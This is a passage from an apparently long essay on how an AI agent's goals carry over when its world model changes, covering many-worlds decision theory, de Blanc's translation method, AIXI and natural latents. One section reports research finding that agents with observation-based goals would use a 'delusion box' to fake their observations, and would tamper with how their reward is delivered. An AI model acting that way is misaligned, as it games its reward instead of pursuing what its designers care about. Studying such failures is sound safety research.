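The claim that values shift is weaker than it sounds, because the essay uses "values" for almost any way in which part of a mind controls something. At a stretch, this definition includes even a thermostat. In the narrower sense of a utility function, an agent's values can change without reversing any earlier preference, since the agent can add a value for o* and keep all its old ones.

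Benson-Tilsen also raises an objection to the whole argument. The old agent could use the new understanding but follow a recommendation only when the predicted consequences have an unambiguous meaning in its old language. The robot would then use the second door to the living room and leave the neighbour's flat alone. But in the case of the bedroom under the living room, this rule would also stop the robot from searching where it always has. An agent that refuses every action with an unfamiliar result also behaves as if k were always below the threshold, which is a mistake if the new outcome is very good.

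In *The Fraught Voyage of Aligned Novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen compares a growing mind to the philosopher Otto Neurath's ship, which its sailors must rebuild while at sea. Some parts of a mind are provisional and will have to change as it grows. A part can also have new effects even if it stays the same, just as code behaves differently when someone alters a function it calls. An observer who once predicted the mind's effects correctly may therefore be wrong about them later.

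The essay adds that values and understanding may not be cleanly separable, at least until a mind has settled on a fixed goal. If so, the proof above covers a relatively easy case, because it assumes that familiar outcomes all keep their old values when the model changes. In real agents, those values may change too. For example, a doctor who learns that many smiling patients are still ill may come to value smiles differently, even those of patients who have recovered.

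## A test case: many-worlds quantum mechanics

Many-worlds quantum mechanics adds a new affordance, even though it looks like the easiest case for "it all adds up to normality". It fits the same observations as its rivals, nobody can reach another branch, and Yudkowsky advised his readers to carry on as before. But a model also contains a new affordance if it adds an outcome to an old action, and many-worlds does this to every toss of a quantum coin. Someone who believes in many worlds expects both results of the toss instead of one, and may start to care how good and bad outcomes are spread across the branches.

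### One wave function, many results

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, which can combine states that seem to exclude each other, such as spin up and spin down. Yet nobody sees a measuring device show both. In the 1950s the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the wave function always follows the same equation, even during a measurement, so the combination spreads to the device and the person reading it.

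*Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2014) describes an experimenter, Alice, who measures a particle that is an equal combination of up and down. Afterwards the wave function has two parts, one in which the detector reads "up" and Alice has seen "up", and one in which it reads "down" and she has seen "down". Neither copy of Alice sees a mixture. Traces of the result soon spread through the surroundings, and from then on each part evolves as if the other did not exist. Physicists call this process decoherence and call the parts branches.

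Each branch has a weight, the squared size of a number called its amplitude, and the weights add up to 1. In textbook quantum mechanics, only one of the possible results happens, and each result's weight is its probability. This is the Born rule, which many experiments have confirmed. If many-worlds is true, every result with a weight above zero happens, so it is less clear what the weight measures.

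Alice's notebook would look the same whether there is one world or many. Suppose she makes 1,000 measurements with equal weights for up and down. A single-world theory gives a probability of more than 99.8 per cent that she records between 450 and 550 ups, and in many-worlds the branches with such records have more than 99.8 per cent of the weight. Many-worlds also allows large-scale states to interfere, which one rival theory forbids, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), but this makes no difference to ordinary experience.

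Some critics deny that many-worlds predicts these records at all. *Against Many Worlds* (Adlam and Barandes, 2026) argues that almost any pattern of results occurs in some branch, so a believer has no good reason to expect the Born rule to hold tomorrow. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) replies that the theory can include a probability law for records, as single-world theories do, and that this law makes the familiar patterns highly probable. If the critics are right, many-worlds fails even the strict version of Egan's law. Otherwise it passes, but a believer still has to decide how to act.

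### Spreading a rescue across branches

Suppose a cave-in has trapped some miners behind either the left or the right tunnel, and a rescue team has time to dig through only one. The team has no idea which tunnel the miners are behind. It could dig on the left, or it could toss a quantum coin and dig on the left after heads and on the right after tails. A single-world agent rates these plans equally, because each has a 50 per cent chance of saving the miners.

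On the many-worlds view, the plans have different results. The miners' position is already settled, so it is the same in every branch that splits from the present one. Digging on the left therefore saves them in all of those branches or in none, while choosing the side by coin toss saves them in exactly half, whichever side they are on.

Let w be the share of branches, by weight, in which the miners survive. An agent that values w itself gives the coin 0.5 and the left tunnel 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. But an agent could value w in other ways:

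| Value of a share w | Quantum coin | Left tunnel | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| √w | 0.71 | 0.5 | Coin |
| w² | 0.25 | 0.5 | Left tunnel |
| 1 if the miners survive in any branch, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Coin |

The old utility function covers only two cases, survival (w = 1) and death (w = 0), and all four rules give the same result in each. As in the general proof, the old values don't determine the value of the new outcome.

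The square-root agent's preference is so strong that it would choose a quantum device that saved the miners in only 30 per cent of branches over digging on the left, because √0.3 is about 0.55, which is more than 0.5. A single-world agent would see this as cutting the miners' chances from 50 per cent to 30.

People have similar preferences about things they can spread out within one world. A parent sending two children across a dangerous sea may put them on separate ships. If each ship is equally likely to sink, separating the children doesn't change the expected number of survivors, but it makes losing both less likely. Many-worlds lets an agent think about its own future in the same way.

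In *Morality and Many Worlds* (2002), the computer scientist Hal Finney proposed a less radical way to care about branches, in which people try to shift weight towards the branches that contain what matters most to them. For example, a driver who speeds down a residential street and hits nobody has still reduced the weight of the branches in which the local children survive, and Finney counted this as actual harm. Before driving, this driver has the same reason to slow down as a single-world driver who cares about the risk. Afterwards, only the single-world driver can be relieved that nothing happened.

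Finney was responding to a story by Egan about the Qusp, a computer that keeps a mind from making different decisions in different branches. A single-world agent would have no use for such a safeguard. Finney doubted that the safeguard required special hardware, because an ordinary computer already gives the same output for the same input, and differences in the environment would still lead a mind on a Qusp to decide differently across branches.

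### Quantum randomness against extinction

One proposal applies the miners' coin to human extinction. People would use quantum random numbers to make some major decisions, such as whether a large foundation should invest in a particular AI company, so that different branches would face different dangers. If each of two branches has a 50 per cent risk of extinction, the chance that at least one survives is 50 per cent when they are sure to share a fate and 1 − 0.5² = 75 per cent when their fates are independent.

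The plan would not raise anyone's chance of survival or the expected weight of the branches in which humanity survives. It appeals only to someone who places extra value on survival in at least one branch. Conversely, someone who especially dreads a disaster happening in any branch has a reason to avoid the coin in the miners' case, because it guarantees that the miners die in some branches and live in others.

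The proposal lists several drawbacks. Randomising decisions is inconvenient, and it makes the average result worse when people already know the best option. Trivial decisions, such as what colour to paint a house, wouldn't make the dangers differ enough between branches, so people would have to randomise important ones. And if many-worlds is false, the effort is useless.

Critics replied that there are already so many branches that one more deliberate split is astronomically unlikely to determine whether anyone survives in any of them. Quantum noise also affects how DNA recombines when egg and sperm cells form, so different people are born in different branches, and their societies should diverge within a few centuries without deliberate splitting. The author accepted that these points made the idea less exciting. They count most against the rule in the last row of the table, which gives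 no credit for extra surviving branches. The square-root agent would still gain from a better spread, so a different argument is needed against its preference.

### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational believer in many-worlds must weight branches by the Born rule. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, by the philosopher David Wallace (2009), turned this argument into a full proof. Wallace's agent knows the quantum state and chooses between bets on measurements. The bets give rewards to the agent's successors, the later copies of itself in different branches.

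Some premises concern the acts available to the agent. It can give any reward to all its successors, and it can split a branch into parts with any weights. It can also erase details that don't matter to it, such as the record of which result won a prize. If an act is available, so are acts that differ from it very slightly.

The other premises concern the agent's preferences:

- Ordering: its preferences are consistent, so if it prefers a to b and b to c, it prefers a to c.
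- Diachronic consistency: if every successor will prefer one next step to another, the agent already prefers the plan with that step.
- Microstate indifference: it doesn't care about microscopic details that leave the large-scale state of a branch the same.
- Branching indifference: it doesn't care about a split that leaves every successor's reward unchanged.
- State supervenience: its preferences depend only on the physical state in which an act leaves its branch, and not on how someone describes the act.
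- Continuity: if it prefers one act to another, very small changes to the acts don't reverse this.

The proof begins with an equal combination of up and down. One bet pays a prize on up, and the other pays the same prize on down. If the successors erase the record of the result, both bets lead to the same physical state, in which half the weight has a prize and half has none. By state supervenience, the agent is indifferent between the bets when erasure follows. The successors are indifferent to the erasure, so by diachronic consistency the agent is also indifferent between the original bets.

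Unequal weights take one more step. Suppose a prize goes to a branch of weight 2/3, and a branch of weight 1/3 gets nothing. The successor with the prize can split its branch into two parts of weight 1/3 each, and doesn't mind doing so. Now there are three equal branches, and two of them have prizes. The agent must therefore value the original bet exactly as it values a prize in two out of three equal branches. Repeating such steps and using continuity, Wallace showed that the agent must maximise

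Σ w(r | a) · u(r), summing over the rewards r,

where w(r | a) is the total weight of the branches in which act a leads to reward r. This is the expected utility formula with weights in place of probabilities, so the agent bets exactly as it would in a single world.

Branching indifference rules out the obvious alternative of counting every branch equally. An agent who counted branches would value a prize more if the winner made an extra measurement afterwards, because two branches out of three would then have prizes instead of one out of two. Wallace argued that nobody could follow such a rule, because branches split constantly and have no definite number. In an earlier paper, *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, he had also argued that an agent who cared about the number of branches would have to work out how much splitting each choice would cause over the whole life of the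 universe.

### Greaves and Price on what to care about

Decision theory usually deals with uncertainty, but an agent who knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about before a measurement. Greaves argued that Alice should expect to see "up" and should also expect to see "down", though no copy of her will see both. On this view, the weights in Wallace's formula are a "caring measure", which is how much the agent cares about each successor.

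In one of her examples, a person who hates olives can sign a form. If she signs, the successor who sees "up" has to eat olives and the successor who sees "down" gets chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither eats anything. Suppose she prefers nothing to olives as strongly as she prefers chocolate to nothing. Then she should sign only if she cares more about the successor who gets the chocolate.

Greaves didn't think the earlier versions of the Deutsch–Wallace proof showed that an agent must care about branches in proportion to their weight. They assumed that an agent is indifferent between ways of making the same measurement, which she found hard to justify without uncertainty. She preferred to treat caring in proportion to weight as close to a basic principle of rationality, much as people take it for granted that they should care about their own future selves. On this view, the Born rule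 is a reasonable way to extend one's values, but the alternatives haven't been proved irrational.

The philosopher Huw Price went further in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008). He argued that many-worlds adds something real for agents to have preferences about, the whole collection of branches, and that the proof rules out such preferences only by assuming that value belongs to what happens inside each branch. In many-worlds, somebody lives through the unlucky outcome of a gamble even if the gamble succeeds in another branch, whereas in a single world that outcome usually wouldn't exist.

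Price imagined losing a leg to a shark and hearing that surgeons could grow him a new one by copying the other. He would accept a small risk of failure. He then imagined learning that the surgeons would copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who would wake up in another ward without it. Price felt much worse about this, and imagining that the other ward was in a branch of very low weight didn't help. He concluded that choosing between branches is partly a question of fairness between their inhabitants, and that adding up weighted benefits may be the wrong way to answer it.

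Wallace replied that someone with Price's concerns can give terrible outcomes a much lower utility and still follow the Born rule. He also replied that someone who refuses to accept any weight of suffering, however tiny, violates continuity. The first reply doesn't help with the miners. Whatever utilities the agent gives to their survival and death, both plans are worth ½u(survival) + ½u(death), so changing those utilities can't make the coin better than the other plan.

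Wallace comes closer in his answer to another example, in which a student might like the idea of studying physics in one branch and history in another, even though she prefers physics to history. He said "history after a random choice" could count as a different reward from plain history. In the same way, the square-root agent could treat "survival here and death elsewhere" as a separate outcome with its own utility. That would make its behaviour compatible with the Born rule, but the agent would still choose the coin when a single-world agent had no reason to. The theorem would then no longer show that believers in many worlds should choose as before.

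### Which premise excludes the square-root agent

Wallace's proof doesn't exclude the square-root agent directly, because his agent knows the quantum state. If the team knew how many miners each plan would save in each branch, valuing √w would lead to the same choices as valuing w, since a larger share always has a larger square root. The choices differ only when the team is also unsure of an ordinary fact, such as where the miners are.

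In that case, if each successor cares only about the branches that grow out of its own, the relevant premise is diachronic consistency. Suppose the coin lands heads. The team in that branch can dig on the left, which it values at 0.5, or toss again and follow the new result, which it values at 0.71. So it tosses again, but the next toss leaves it in the same position, and it never digs. Before the first toss, though, the team saw no advantage in a second one, because both plans save the miners in half the branches. Wallace defended diachronic consistency by arguing that deliberate action takes time and becomes impossible if an agent is constantly in conflict with its successors, as this team is.

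But an agent can avoid this conflict if its successors keep caring about every branch since the first toss. The team that got heads then digs on the left, because it knows that the team that got tails is digging on the right and it still wants the digging spread across both sides. This agent violates state supervenience instead, because its preferences depend on what happens outside its own branch. Wallace briefly defends state supervenience by saying that an act's effects on non-actual states are irrelevant. But someone who believes in many-worlds thinks the other branches are actual, so this defence gives them no reason to ignore those branches.

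Price therefore seems right that rationality alone doesn't require an agent to value each branch separately. *One world versus many* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about a range of strategies, including one for a "future self distribution engineer", who values combinations of outcomes across branches. The paper argues that calling such strategies irrational is dogma when they have clear rules and coherent motives. It also points out that if the Born rule is only one of several reasonable attitudes, Deutsch and Wallace's argument can't explain why experiments should lead anyone to that rule, which is a problem for believers in many-worlds.

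The consistent square-root agent must also decide which branches to count. Suppose it includes those that split off before the cave-in, which make up 99.9 per cent of the weight, and that the miners are safe in all of them. Then the coin gives w = 0.9995, while digging on the left gives either 1 or 0.999. The coin is still better, but its advantage is now less than a ten-thousandth of the difference between saving the miners in all the remaining branches and saving them in none. Very slight evidence about which tunnel the miners are in would outweigh it. To keep its strong preference for the coin, the agent has to start counting at about the time of the accident, and nothing in quantum mechanics justifies choosing that moment.

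## Translating a goal from one model into another

In the miners' case, both old outcomes have an obvious place in the new model, where survival is a share of 1 and death is a share of 0. The robot that crashed after its upgrade had no such correspondence, because its new model described only particles. De Blanc proposed a way to calculate a correspondence from the two models. If the agent can work out which old states each new state resembles, it can use the utilities of those old states to evaluate the new one.

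### States, actions and observations

De Blanc's method applies to finite state models, which have a limited number of states that the agent can't see directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation. Both the move and the observation can be partly random.

Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which the column for a state lists the probabilities of each next state if the agent takes x there. The model also has one output matrix A, in which the column for a state lists the probabilities of each observation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also builds its definition of a world model from an account of which states produce which observations and how actions change the state.

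Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The utility function U₀ gives a number to every state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The map is also a matrix, with one column for each new state, and the numbers in each column add up to 1. A new state's utility is then a weighted average of old utilities:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(i | s) · U₀(i), summing over the old states i.

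The map runs from new to old because the new states are the ones that need values.

### Choosing the map

De Blanc set three requirements for φ:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone labels their states.
- If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart.
- If they have nearly the same structure, φ should be nearly a one-to-one match.

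The requirement about similar models is the useful one, because an agent whose new model has exactly the same structure as the old one doesn't need to translate its goal. De Blanc expected the old and new models to be similar because both describe the same reality. This is reasonable for the parts of the world the agent has explored, but the old model may have been badly wrong about the rest.

To find φ, de Blanc added a second map, from old states to new ones, which he called φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. He wanted each model to be able to simulate the other. To simulate the new model, the agent translates a new state into old ones with φ, uses the old model to predict the result of action x, and translates that prediction back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to the new model's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ. The models' predicted observations should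 also be similar, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same conditions apply in the other direction.

De Blanc measured closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true probability distribution and q is an approximation to it, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it rises as q gives less probability to things that p makes likely. For example, if a coin is certain to land heads, an approximation that gives heads a 50 per cent chance has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. One that gives heads a 1 per cent chance has a divergence of about 4.6, and one that rules out heads has an infinite divergence. For two matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

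Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen this measure, which changes if p and q swap places. De Blanc always uses the model's own prediction as p, so the total heavily penalises a translation that rules out something the model allows. That seems a sensible aim, but he gave no argument that other measures would do worse, and he called the whole method ad hoc.

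### From four cells to five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays in place. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the rightmost cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

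De Blanc thought the agent should still go to the right end. It could perhaps stop one cell short, since the corridor is longer than it had believed, but any other answer would be strange.

He searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small changes that lower the total. Such a search can get stuck at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result. The map φ was:

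| New cell | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only cell 4 in the old model had any utility, so the last column gives the new utilities, which are 1 for the fifth cell and 0 for the others. The agent goes to the right end, as it should.

The new middle cell is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. If the goal had been to get as far right as possible, with old utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the middle cell would have a utility of about 2.5.

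The two models simulate each other less well than this result suggests. In the new model, moving right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4. Simulating that move through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and makes cell 5 more likely. De Blanc remarked that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the old cells, which return to themselves with probabilities of at least 0.85, but the new middle cell does so with a probability of only 0.276. None of this matters for the agent's actual goal, because φ translates the right end clearly.

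The method succeeds here because the models share their actions and observations. Seeing the right-hand wall links the new cell 5 to the old cell 4. If two states produced the same observations and responded to every action in the same way, the method could not tell them apart, even if the agent's goal concerned only one of them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology and upgrading it raise so many hard philosophical questions. An algorithm can still work when those questions have obvious answers, as they do in the corridor.

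### New actions and the limits of averaging

De Blanc assumed that the agent's body fixes its possible actions and observations, and left the replacement of its sensors or motors to later researchers. His method can handle an old action that leads to a new state, such as pushing the wall panel, but it can't handle a new action, because his total compares T₁ˣ with T₀ˣ for every action x and a new action has no matrix in the old model.

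An agent could leave new actions out of the comparison and choose φ using only the old ones. Every new state would still get a utility, including those in the neighbour's flat, but φ does not depend on what the agent values. If the flat looks like the owner's living room and the robot can move around it in the same way, φ will tend to match the two, and the neighbour's coins will count as the owner's. The robot would then assign the trip a definite value without considering whose coins they were.

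De Blanc didn't discuss a further limit, which follows directly from his definition of φ. Let m be the lowest utility of any old state and M the highest. The probabilities φ(i | s) are never negative and add up to 1, so for every new state s

m = Σ φ(i | s) · m ≤ Σ φ(i | s) · U₀(i) ≤ Σ φ(i | s) · M = M.

The expression in the middle is U₁(s). A new state's utility can't fall outside the old range, however good or bad the state is. The expected utility of a new action can't either, because it is an average of such utilities.

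For example, suppose the old model allows the robot to collect at most eight coins, each with a utility of 1. Because φ averages old values, it can't exceed the highest of them, so ten coins from the neighbour's floor can be worth at most 8. The translation therefore can't preserve even the simple rule "every coin counts for 1". In the patient example, the old utilities ran from 0 to 10, so a smiling patient who is still ill can't score below 0, even if the agent ought to give that outcome a negative value.

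The lower bound is more dangerous than the upper bound. Suppose old utilities run from 0 to 10, and a new action has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster worse than anything in the old model. The disaster's translated utility is at least 0, so the action is worth at least 9, and the agent will choose it over a certain 8. This matters less if the old model already contained very bad outcomes, such as everyone's death. The upper bound helps somewhat, because it stops a strange new option from outscoring every old one by a huge margin. But it doesn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong drug, because a smiling patient who is ill could still get the full 10.

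### Goals about observations

An agent does not need to translate its goal if the goal concerns only what it perceives. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment and tries to maximise a reward that arrives with its observations. Its model of what causes the reward may change completely, but it can still add up the rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a much wider class of goals by assigning utilities to whole histories of actions and observations, but it keeps the sets of possible actions and observations fixed.

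Even this approach leaves some outcomes without an obvious value. Some of the hypotheses AIXI considers predict a history only up to some point. On one interpretation, the agent might die there, and its designer has to decide how much a history that ends early is worth. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action earns 1 at each step, while a risky action earns 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. If nothing after the end counts, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter argued that it is equally natural to treat the missing predictions as ignorance, which calls for a different calculation.

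De Blanc's objection is that designers care about changes in the world, and a reward is only a stand-in for them. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made this objection precise with a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its own observations. Let P be the agent's probability that such a box exists, 1 the maximum reward at each step, and r the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, while not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). So the agent will use the box once

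P > 1 / (2 − r).

If r is 0.5, the agent needs to be only about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau argued that agents that pursue a goal defined by observations, or try to predict their observations correctly, would also use the box. Only an agent seeking knowledge would not use it all the time, because observations it has written for itself give it no information about the outside world.

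More evidence won't necessarily correct such an agent. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an idealised agent that gets a large reward when something in the world satisfies its designers. The agent may conclude that the act of sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. A goal about observations assigns a value to the new action of turning the coin counter to 1,000, but that value is far too high.

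In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) recommended that an agent infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the states of that model. He illustrated this with his dogs, which he couldn't see as he wrote. He believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from this that they were reasonably happy. Someone who cares about the dogs themselves has no reason to put on goggles that show happy dogs. Hibbard supported the proposal with two simple examples but did not prove that a broad class of agents would avoid deluding themselves.

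This repair reintroduces the problem of translation, because the designer can't know in advance what the agent's learned model will contain. Hibbard proposed giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, to match to something in that model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He also thought that in many real-world settings an agent should keep learning its model, so it may have to find the match again whenever the model changes.

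### Keeping the original ontology

The agent could also predict with its new model but evaluate outcomes only in the terms of the old one. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai suggested that people already do roughly this, keeping their everyday ontology and values and using formulas from modern physics only where these improve a prediction. For example, an engineer can use relativity to correct a satellite's clock without deciding which patterns of particles constitute pain.

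This works well as long as somebody can describe the new predictions in the old terms, but that description is itself a translation. If the robot's new model predicts an arrangement of particles, something has to count the coins in that arrangement before the old function can return a value. The old terms may also leave out whatever makes the new outcome important, as with the varnished floor.

A more careful agent could adopt a new utility function only after checking that it agreed with the old one wherever the old one was defined. This check would catch many bad translations of familiar outcomes, but every extension u_k in the earlier proof would pass it.

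Designers could also start with an ontology rich enough that the agent never has to abandon it. De Blanc imagined a programmer who describes a whole family of possible models, specifies utilities in one of them and has a program translate these to all the others before turning the agent on. The agent then always has a complete utility function, but the programmer has still used the same kind of maps, just earlier, and they cover only models in the family. De Blanc also considered specifying utilities for some states of a single model and having the agent generalise to the rest. The agent would then still have to choose a value for k.

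An agent that keeps a single ontology can also predict everything and still attach its goal to the wrong things. Suppose a robot can think only in terms of classical particles, and values arrangements of them that form coins. When quantum experiments contradict classical physics, it can't adopt quantum mechanics as its ontology, but it can suppose that a vast classical computer is simulating a quantum world and feeding it observations. Its predictions will be good and its utility function will always be defined. But in this model the coins under the sofa are only data in the computer, so the robot may give them no value, even though the wording of its goal hasn't changed.

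### Preferences over events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2020) questioned whether a utility function needs complete descriptions of the world. He criticised the view that preferences apply to physical configurations of the universe, from which the agent must work out whether they contain beauty, consciousness or anything else it cares about. He preferred a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "the jar contains six coins". These events need not be built from complete worlds, because someone could always describe an event in more detail. Tables and quarks also have equal standing, since the agent infers both from experience.

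The utilities of events must fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This lets the robot keep a value for "six coins" even when physics gives it a more detailed account of coins. Suppose its new model distinguishes cases where all six coins are the owner's from cases where a guest dropped some of them. Given that there are six coins, these cases have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the robot still values six coins at 6, and the two cases have utilities a and b, then

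0.9a + 0.1b = 6.

Both cases could be worth 6, or the owner's coins could be worth 7 and the mixed ones −3. Unlike de Blanc's averages, these utilities can lie far outside the old range. There is only one equation for the two utilities, so the agent's old preferences don't determine either one.

A reviewer of Demski's essay agreed that changes of ontology are a real problem, but thought the framework offered only "some hint of a solution". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how their values change as it learns. The reviewer also thought an agent could keep a utility function, and pointed to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that defines utility over the computations the universe runs. The theory's main drawback is a condition called the monotonicity principle, roughly that running more computations can never make things worse.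 An agent under that condition couldn't simply value the absence of a computation, such as one that constitutes someone's suffering.

Newly discovered actions are harder still for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, count it as an advantage that the framework covers only events the agent can consider and thinks possible. Savage's theory, by contrast, requires preferences even about absurd acts, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains. But before the owner loaded the building plan, the framework also left out "the robot fetches coins from the neighbour's flat", because the robot didn't think that event was possible. The event had no probability or utility, so there is no equation like the one for the guest's coins to limit the trip's utility.

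## Concepts shared by models that make the same predictions

An agent can translate a goal into its new model only if that model contains something that corresponds to the concept the goal uses. But two models can make the same predictions and still have very different contents, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers equally well with a large neural network. If Alice cares about the die's bias, it isn't obvious that she could find it in Bob's network.

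Different minds seem to arrive at similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of its possible meanings before they heard it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) used this fast learning as evidence that concepts tend to converge, and asked when one agent can be certain that another agent's model contains its concept.

### Mediation and redundancy

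A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Alice sees the rolls of the die but not its bias, so the bias is a latent variable in her model. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who divide some of their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of results. The agents may still explain these results with completely different latent variables.

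A latent variable Λ mediates between the two parts if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

A mediator accounts for everything that two parts of a system have in common. A die's bias, for example, is a mediator between the first thousand rolls and the next thousand. If Alice knows the bias, she learns nothing more about the next thousand rolls from the first thousand.

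A latent variable Λ′ is redundant if either part is enough to work it out:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The colour of a bicycle is redundant in this sense, because any small patch of a photograph of the frame reveals it.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. The complete record of X₁ always mediates but contains too much to be a useful concept, and a constant is always redundant but contains no information. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. A thermometer gives the same reading in any region, and once we know the temperature, the exact motions of molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant one.

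Their main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both of these always equal Λ′, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can therefore calculate it from Bob's latent variables, as long as his mediate between the same observations. This holds however much extra detail Bob's network contains. If his variable is a natural latent too, each can calculate the other's.

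Wentworth and Lorell also proved that this guarantee holds for a mediator only if it is a natural latent. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since both mediate. If Alice can recover her variable from any mediator Bob uses, she must be able to recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is redundancy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Natural Latents*, a commenter noted that the proof must assume that Alice's variable mediates. Otherwise a constant would qualify, because she can calculate a constant from anything.

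Many sets of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ obey a strict constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are otherwise independent. Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far each condition fails. The redundancy error ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after someone sees only one part, in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The mediation error ε_med is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used, between the actual probabilities and those that would hold if the parts were independent given Λ. The uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is then at most

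ε_med + 2ε_red.

### Two thousand tosses of a coin

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol tosses a coin in two batches of 1,000. She starts out thinking every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After each batch, she notes which side came up more often.

The tosses are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε_med is 0. The majority side is nearly redundant, because both batches will have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, averaged over all possible biases. As a rough check, a thousand tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. This happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, which gives an average of about 0.06 bits.

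The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. The same bound holds for any other variable that makes the two batches independent, whatever model it comes from.

The majority side isn't a natural latent, though, because it accounts for only about 0.9 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information the two batches share. If the first batch has 950 heads, Carol should expect around 950 in the second, which she couldn't infer from knowing only that the first was mostly heads.

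The bias mediates perfectly, but no finite run of tosses reveals its exact value. Carol could round it, but coarser rounding leaves more of the information shared by the batches unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell have also used a looser "stochastic" version of redundancy, which requires only that someone who has seen one batch would learn little more about the bias from the other. For Carol, the other batch adds about half a bit, however long the batches are, because doubling the number of tosses halves the variance of her estimate.

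They believed they had proved that whenever a variable meets the looser condition, there is another that meets the strict condition almost as well. Then Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a mistake in the proof. In October 2025, Lorell repaired part of the argument in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* by measuring errors differently, but was unsure whether this was the right measure. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes further attempts at a full proof. The theorem about mediators and redundant variables doesn't depend on this result, but the number of everyday concepts it covers may.

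### When Carol can set each toss

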